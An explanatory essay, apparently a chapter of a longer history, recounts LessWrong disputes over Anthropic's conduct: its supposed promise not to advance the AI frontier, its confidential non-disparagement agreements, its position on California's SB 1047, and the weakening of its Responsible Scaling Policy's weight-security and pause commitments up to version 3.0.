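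Staff disagreed about how firm the policy had been. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, talked regularly to senior people at Anthropic before he joined in 2023. He said he had basically never heard of such a commitment until Claude 3 came out. He had heard that Anthropic would think carefully about releases and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety work, but he took this as general thinking about strategy. In the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending the release, someone replied that another employee had confidently called the idea widespread in 2022. Hubinger read that employee's words in private and thought they referred to the same loose strategy.

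Other recollections fall in between. A LessWrong author asked several employees about this at a party, and some said that staying behind the frontier had never been an explicit commitment but might have been something they were generally trying to do a couple of years earlier. Neel Nanda, a researcher who worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, is broadly a fan of the company but wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* of its "clear shift in policies since Claude 1.0" and wished it would explain its reasons in public.

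It was unclear whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. Anthropic mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and noted at the bottom of its table that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. One reader compiled the published results and found GPT-4 Turbo ahead on every benchmark for which both models had scores. Another tried both on 267 word puzzles from the *New York Times*, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Some people who worked with Opus nonetheless found it slightly better than the best public GPT-4.

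Anthropic did not argue that it had kept to Moskovitz's version, though these figures would have allowed it to. Someone who asked the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art reported that it said no, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead. Anthropic has since led the field often enough that it plainly has no such policy now.

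Habryka thought the advertising was enough to condemn the company. He wrote that it directly contradicted "the explicit commitment they made to many people", including Moskovitz, though he was less sure that the model's actual abilities contradicted it. He argued that anyone who wants to enforce such a commitment must act, at the latest, when the company publicly claims to have done the opposite. The commenter he was debating considered exaggerated marketing normal and a poor guide to what a company's leaders think. Habryka answered that if critics can't use a company's public statements as evidence, the company can weasel out of almost anything. This is a good argument about enforcing commitments, but it assumes that Anthropic had made one.

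In a poll, most respondents did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. Habryka objected when a commenter treated this as approval. He thought it was "really quite bad" to violate deployment commitments, whatever the effect of a single release, and that this was one of the main things to judge Anthropic on. Hubinger attributed the affair to an honest miscommunication that had been exaggerated in the retelling. Habryka offered to take "pretty strong bets" against that because he had by then talked to more people, though he did not name them.

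Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought the critics were jumping to conclusions from a couple of impressions of Amodei and one offhand line in a blog post, which someone had turned into a song. In his view, rationalists tend to hear statements of intent as firm commitments and then get very upset when plans change. The critics replied that this was only the evidence they could quote. They had formed their belief over years of conversations with Anthropic's employees, and they thought naming them would be bad form. Ngo said this shifted his view somewhat, but he noted that even his opponents were talking about implication and insinuation, which wishful thinking among safety researchers could also explain. Another sceptic thought the promise was implausible from the start because no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars in investment would keep it for long.

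No one has quoted words definite enough to show that Amodei made a promise and broke it. A pure misunderstanding is also hard to believe, because Moskovitz and Gwern are quite different people and both would have had to err in a direction that suited Anthropic. Most likely, the company's plan changed. It held back the first Claude, employees remember restraint as a rough priority of that period, and Nanda saw a clear shift afterwards. One commenter dated the change to late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps after OpenAI released ChatGPT and competition intensified. Gwern's conversation took place a month before that release.

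Changing a plan is not the same as breaking a promise, but Anthropic owed an explanation to the people who had invested money and taken jobs because of the old plan. The harshest reading is that Amodei left the impression on purpose, to reassure people whose support he needed, but there is no direct public evidence of his intentions. Anthropic could easily have answered the suspicion by saying in March 2024 what its policy had been and when it had changed. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* criticized the company for still not having done so when it released its next major model. Hubinger described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's real strategy by then, and Gwern concluded from the discussion that it would have been wise to read that policy more carefully.

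### The secret non-disparagement agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) reproduces the clause that bound signatories to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". OpenAI backed down after the outcry.

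That summer Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had used similar agreements. He said he was confident, from private information he could not share, that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it and never to reveal the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was "similarly bad".

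Readers had little evidence at first. Habryka would not estimate how many people had signed, or say whether his source had broken a contract by talking to him. One commenter, who wanted to preserve a norm of keeping promises, was uneasy about anyone signing such a contract and then breaking it to report anonymously. Several current employees said they had signed no such agreement, and someone who had left in June 2023 said Anthropic had never offered one. The current employees' denials were weak evidence, since OpenAI's staff had seen their agreement only when they left. The former employee's denial was stronger evidence, and suggested that the practice was not universal.

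Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then replied for the company. According to *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. McCandlish wrote that the company had come to see the practice as conflicting with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, McCandlish added, and the company regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". McCandlish also said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against former staff who raised safety concerns.

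Habryka objected to the word "unclear" and said that, as far as he could tell, the statement was "a straightforward lie". He said the agreements he knew of had stated very clearly that signatories could not mention the non-disparagement clause. Nanda supported this account, writing that his own agreement had been explicit and that he saw no way to misread it. He later published the wording, which bound both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. However, Nanda said it would not greatly surprise him if McCandlish hadn't known about it.

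McCandlish's next comment indirectly conceded the main point. He said Anthropic was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, only that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. Habryka asked him to confirm plainly, for the record, that at least some employees had received such agreements. McCandlish's comments on LessWrong include no answer. One onlooker told Habryka that he had already won, and on the facts this was right. Nanda had published the clause, and he did not think he was the person Habryka had originally meant, which suggests at least two cases. McCandlish's description was false of Nanda's contract, but Nanda guessed that McCandlish was misinformed, which is at least as likely as that he lied.

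The comparison with OpenAI holds only in part, because OpenAI threatened to take away something people had already earned, while Anthropic offered a payment they could decline. Nanda received cash and had no equity at stake. The non-disparagement clause bound Anthropic as well as him, and made exceptions for reporting crimes and regulatory breaches. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated changes to other parts of his agreement, and Nanda thought this unusually decent of the company. In hindsight he felt he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered walking away.

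Another commenter, who had founded a startup, said that severance templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm both contained the same two clauses. Companies want them because a dismissed employee can damage a firm's reputation in ways the firm can't easily answer in public. This makes malice less likely but doesn't answer Habryka's complaint, which was about how the two clauses work together. If people can't say that they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, the public doesn't know to discount their silence, and it looks like approval. This matters more for a company that tells the public its own employees will help hold it to account.

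The timing also counts against Anthropic. It began changing its contracts shortly after the OpenAI scandal, before Habryka wrote anything, but did not announce this until he forced it to. Nanda asked to be released after the thread began, and Anthropic released him from both clauses. He also asked whether the company would still enforce other people's agreements against criticism unrelated to safety. This remained unclear, because McCandlish had promised an exception only for safety and said that Anthropic would continue to honour its existing obligations.

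### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener to make AI companies guard against catastrophes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version, which required developers of powerful models to put safeguards in place and created a state body to oversee those developers. McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* reports that the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop. The bill required each developer to write and follow a safety plan, and it allowed the state's attorney general to sue over an inadequate plan before any harm occurred.

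In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted them to replace enforcement before any harm occurred with a "deterrence model", under which companies would answer for catastrophes they had caused. It also wanted to drop the new oversight body and the protections for whistleblowers. The most detailed response on LessWrong was *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, by Habryka's colleague RobertM. He thought the changes would remove the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes and greatly reduce its effect, good or bad. He was not sure the original bill was good, though he would probably have taken the gamble on it.

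A commenter on RobertM's post argued that liability is a weak deterrent when the damage could far exceed what a company is worth. A company worth $5 billion that causes $1 billion of damage can pay for it, so the threat of liability gives it a reason to be careful. If it causes $400 billion of damage, it can still lose only $5 billion, just over 1 per cent of the harm. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which would work only if insurers could price the risk and survive the smaller disasters.

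Legislators adopted many of the amendments. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporters' account, describes Anthropic as coming out in support after some dithering. Harsher critics pointed out that letters backing a Californian bill normally have the word "support" in the subject line, which this one lacked. One critic counted five of Anthropic's requests as fully met, three as partly met and one as refused, and accused it of trying to kill the bill. A defender replied that Anthropic had wanted a weaker bill that could pass rather than a strong one that could not. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

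Habryka's own criticism was milder. On LessWrong he called Anthropic's letter about the bill good overall, but complained that it covered only catastrophic misuse of AI and hoped this did not reflect the company's real priorities. The accusation that Anthropic tried to kill the bill came from someone else, as did a later complaint about New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in 2025 that the act's fines were a risk to smaller companies, although the act applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. That September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's next attempt to regulate the most powerful models, but still said it would prefer federal rules.

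## The dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

When Habryka asked Anthropic's employees about the company's supposed promise not to push the frontier, many denied that it had broken a promise. They told him to hold Anthropic to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which they said was an explicit commitment. He did, and the resulting dispute is easier to judge than the one over Claude 3 because Anthropic had put this commitment in writing.

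### How the policy worked

Anthropic adopted the RSP on 19 September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025, had developed the general idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it would need before going further. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

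By spring 2025, the policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models that could substantially help amateurs with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Some safeguards made it harder to trick Claude into helping with weapons. Others guarded against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model. Higher thresholds covered models that could help states' weapons programmes or dramatically accelerate AI research. People generally understood these thresholds to require protection against hackers working for governments, though Anthropic never described ASL-4 in much detail.

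Under the policy, a company that has its safeguards ready in time never needs to pause, which gives it a reason to prepare early. In 2023 Habryka thought the policy was unlikely to stop Anthropic, because its security conditions were more like a checklist the company could work through than a test a model might fail. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause, and the two set up a prediction market on the question. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the market stood at about zero by April 2026.

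Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, contained an exception. If another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger, including the danger from its own models, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, kept the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still opens by describing the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

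### The May 2025 change to ASL-3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, kept the same opening promise but narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required protecting model weights from "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights". About a week later, Anthropic announced that it had applied ASL-3 protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4.

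Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected on LessWrong that a company shouldn't quietly weaken a requirement at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic had called the change minor but had not explained which systems it meant, and Greenblatt suspected that the exclusion covered a large share of its technical staff. He also doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised criminals, as ASL-3 still required, if it was not protected against misuse of its own employees' access.

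Anthropic justified this by arguing that model theft contributed little to the risks at this level. Greenblatt answered that ASL-3 security had to last until a model reached the ASL-4 thresholds. By then, he said, AI might be speeding up AI research about fivefold, so the theft of such a model would matter a great deal.

The timing also suggested that Anthropic had been violating the old standard, since it otherwise had little reason to change it then. Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to maintain. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was correct. Greenblatt did not think the lapse mattered much for Opus 4 itself, and said that other companies mostly had worse policies.

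A later account by Karnofsky makes the suspicion more plausible. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some believed it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower standard. If the wording before May required the higher standard, Anthropic was probably not going to meet it by the time Opus 4 was ready.

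In the same discussion Greenblatt predicted that if Anthropic couldn't meet a requirement, its leaders would do whatever they thought best, if necessary by loosening the policy substantially and pointing to less careful competitors. They did so nine months later.

### Who counts as an "insider"

Habryka made his own accusation in November 2025, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, had publicly raised the same point more than two months earlier. Habryka had already sent Anthropic a version of the argument when he published the piece, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did.

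The argument was mostly about wording. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers, and it listed corporate espionage teams among them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep copies of Claude's weights in many of their ordinary data centres. Habryka thought an espionage team at one of these companies could probably obtain the weights if a senior executive backed it. He reasoned that the weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, so Anthropic was probably breaking its promise.

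Two exceptions in the policy might have cleared Anthropic, but Habryka argued that neither applied. One excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to develop novel attacks. He replied that the hosts would not need novel attacks, and that a list broad enough to include Amazon and Google would have well over ten groups. The other, from May, excluded sophisticated insiders. Everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, not people at any company that runs its models.

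He did not consider hosting Claude this way especially reckless, and was not sure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. "What I do care about is the RSP meaning anything at all", he wrote in the comments. He hoped that if everyone knew the policy did not predict what Anthropic would do, people would work on ways of governing AI that did not depend on companies policing themselves.

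Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, thanked Habryka for holding the company accountable. He said that ASL-3 protections covered every place where Anthropic deployed its models, including cloud providers, and that it had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant that those providers could not extract the weights even with an executive's backing, and agreed that Anthropic was in compliance if so. Clinton replied in a brief email that the May update dealt with the concern. This differed from his first defence because it meant that Anthropic had never promised to withstand the threat Habryka described.

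Karnofsky also relied on the May update. He doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at the current level of AI. He was mainly worried about terrorists, alone or in small groups, and thought it natural to treat everyone with authorised access as an insider, wherever they worked. A quick search had turned up a definition by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. Habryka had by then asked roughly 5 to 15 people, many with some background in security, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was the unusual one. Another commenter searched a report on securing model weights and found that nearly every passage about insider threats mentioned only employees.

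Habryka estimated that on Karnofsky's reading there were 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders, while he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the definition concerned access to *systems* that process the weights, which data-centre executives clearly have. Karnofsky then admitted he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he did not know why the policy was worded differently.

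This admission weakened his defence. If only people with authorised access to the weights are sophisticated insiders, the exclusion does not cover most of the people Habryka was worried about. If the exclusion does cover the heads of Google's and Microsoft's AI work, Anthropic would apparently not count it as a security incident when one of them downloaded Claude to study how it was built, which Habryka found very hard to believe.

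Habryka had the better reading of the text, though he claimed only 75 per cent confidence that a neutral third party would agree. He did not establish that Anthropic had breached the policy, which depends on what the hosts could actually do. Clinton would not discuss specific partners, and Karnofsky guessed, without much confidence, that people without authorised access would find the weights quite difficult to extract. Habryka estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that any of the three had a capable team, and about 6 per cent that one would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. So the practical danger was small, but Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker and then could not say consistently who belonged to it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer text in the next version.

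### Version 3.0

In the next version, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the forefront.

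Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to unilaterally. Its plans include a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promised to stay in line with the recommendations where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. For theft of model weights at the ASL-3 level, the recommendations include precautions against "opportunistic theft", close to the aim Karnofsky had described to Habryka. Anthropic (2026) announced the new RSP as a "voluntary framework". In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July,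 has the same basic structure.

Karnofsky, who had led the work on the new version, wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. He had wanted them to embarrass companies into preparing safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, none of which needed ironclad promises. In its first post on the idea, in 2023, METR had suggested an escape clause for a developer that believed its competitors' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it.

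Karnofsky also thought the old policy had started to do harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the ASL-4 thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the weights from governments by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. He believed this prospect was distorting the company's risk assessments. He also did not expect a lone pause to alarm anyone. Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months and a large trial later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused on such inconclusive evidence would appear to be raising a false alarm.

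The history of escape clauses supports Karnofsky's argument less than he suggests. The exception in version 2 applied only if a competitor crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz pointed out that under version 3.0, Anthropic could be the first to cross one. A reader of the old policy could reasonably have expected revisions without expecting this change.

### Was it a promise?

Karnofsky accepted that people had easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Habryka said it was more than an impression, because employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company in this way. Some had said they would pause if they couldn't protect the weights against state-backed hackers. They had told him that the policy might change as the company learned more, but never that it held only if competitors adopted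 something similar. He called the switch a meaningful breaking of a promise.

Most of those conversations were private, like the ones about the frontier, but this time he could also quote a public one. In 2023 a critic had complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and called the criticism one of several "exceedingly lazy takes". After version 3.0, Hubinger defended this reply, saying he had claimed that the text was clear, not that Anthropic would never change it. He added that his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely and thought people should put less faith in the approach.

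Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pause under some condition if it can rewrite the condition whenever it likes. He imagined telling a LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy clearly ruled out sharing private messages, then amending the policy a week later and sharing them. Nobody would accept the excuse that he had only been describing the policy at the time. The analogy is good because the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and Hubinger had dismissed the doubt by citing how clear the text was.

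One Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's comment out of context but agreed with much of the larger complaint. Thomas wrote that the policy's first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a "much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects. He said this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism, and he counted himself among those who had acted poorly. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that he did not think Anthropic was making any kind of U-turn. Karnofsky was surprised to have seen so few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of those promises.

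Habryka exempted Karnofsky from the charge of misleading people, saying that Karnofsky's comments had been clear and consistent over time. Another commenter disagreed, citing a report in which Karnofsky described commitments to delay AI development "if needed". The report also suggested an escape clause for when less careful developers are close to building something more capable.

For years Habryka had told Anthropic's staff that they could not protect the company's model weights from state-backed hackers and would have to change the ASL-4 standard before they needed to meet it. He said almost all of them dismissed this, and many told him to defer to Clinton, who had far more experience. Karnofsky later conceded most of Habryka's point in his explanation of version 3.0. Habryka thought the staff's overconfidence had also misled people outside the company, who supported racing China because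 they assumed American companies could keep their models from being stolen. Someone who had discussed AI security with funders and think tanks replied that nobody there had ever mentioned Anthropic's policy. Habryka said he had meant people who did not work in security.

Even so, Habryka did not want Anthropic to keep the old policy. He called it "obviously unworkable", said the company should never have published it given its aims, and thought that abandoning it was right. He believed Anthropic should stop building more powerful models and campaign for a pause, but not because of the RSP, since a company that stopped for that reason would seem to have restricted itself by accident and to want everyone else restricted too. This is consistent with his complaint, because a person can be right to break a foolish promise and still owe something to those who relied on it. When Thomas described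 Anthropic as "committed" to parts of version 3.0, Habryka asked staff to stop using the word and say "intending".

### Direct limits or conditional commitments

The dispute reflected an older disagreement about strategy. Habryka recalled that around 2023 he and others wanted to convince governments that AI was already moving too fast and should slow down at once, for instance by limiting the computing power used in training. Others thought that policymakers and companies were not ready for this but might agree to act later if tests showed that a model had become dangerous. Most of the movement's resources went to the second plan, which required organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to design the tests, and people inside companies and governments to write the commitments.

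Habryka thought version 3.0 showed that the second plan had failed. He said that no country had signed up to such commitments, that the few companies that tried something similar had regretted it, and that the commitments still had no clear tests to trigger them. "If-then commitments are dead", he wrote, and he urged people who had worked on them to switch to direct regulation.

Karnofsky agreed that some of the founding hopes now looked untenable, but thought the idea of pausing immediately had fared even worse over the same years and had made no progress. He argued that a global pause in 2023 would have sacrificed a lot of useful safety research and prevented almost no risk. Meanwhile, the practice of testing models and matching safeguards to the results had changed how companies behave and had influenced California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI.

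Habryka replied that he had been defending measures that slow AI down from the day they take effect, such as legal liability, a moratorium on new data centres, or taxes on chips, rather than a sudden pause in 2023. He gave the liability provisions in SB 1047 as an example of how close this approach had come to succeeding. He and Karnofsky disagreed about how to classify the European rules, which Habryka considered closer to direct regulation because they bind every large developer immediately. Karnofsky objected, fairly, that Habryka was comparing one specific policy with a whole range of alternatives, which makes it hard to compare the two strategies' records.

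Habryka also had to lower his estimate of how much safety effort the failed plan had taken up. He first said that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 had centred on the RSP. Karnofsky said this did not sound remotely right, and Habryka lowered his estimate to 15 or 20 per cent. The head of METR disputed that her organisation had drawn many experienced researchers away from other technical safety work, and Habryka agreed that it had taken far fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI.

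Several people on the other side have since said they made misjudgments. One participant in the discussion told Habryka that his view of such policies had "aged better than mine" and planned to write about the mistake, but still disagreed with much of Habryka's conclusion. Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote that the company had misjudged the political environment of 2026. Karnofsky said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he known how sacred people would consider it. None of them concluded that Habryka's alternative would have worked. Habryka described its progress as "not great, but also not terrible". A commenter who had campaigned for a conditional treaty, and would gladly have supported an unconditional one, saw no political appetite for either.
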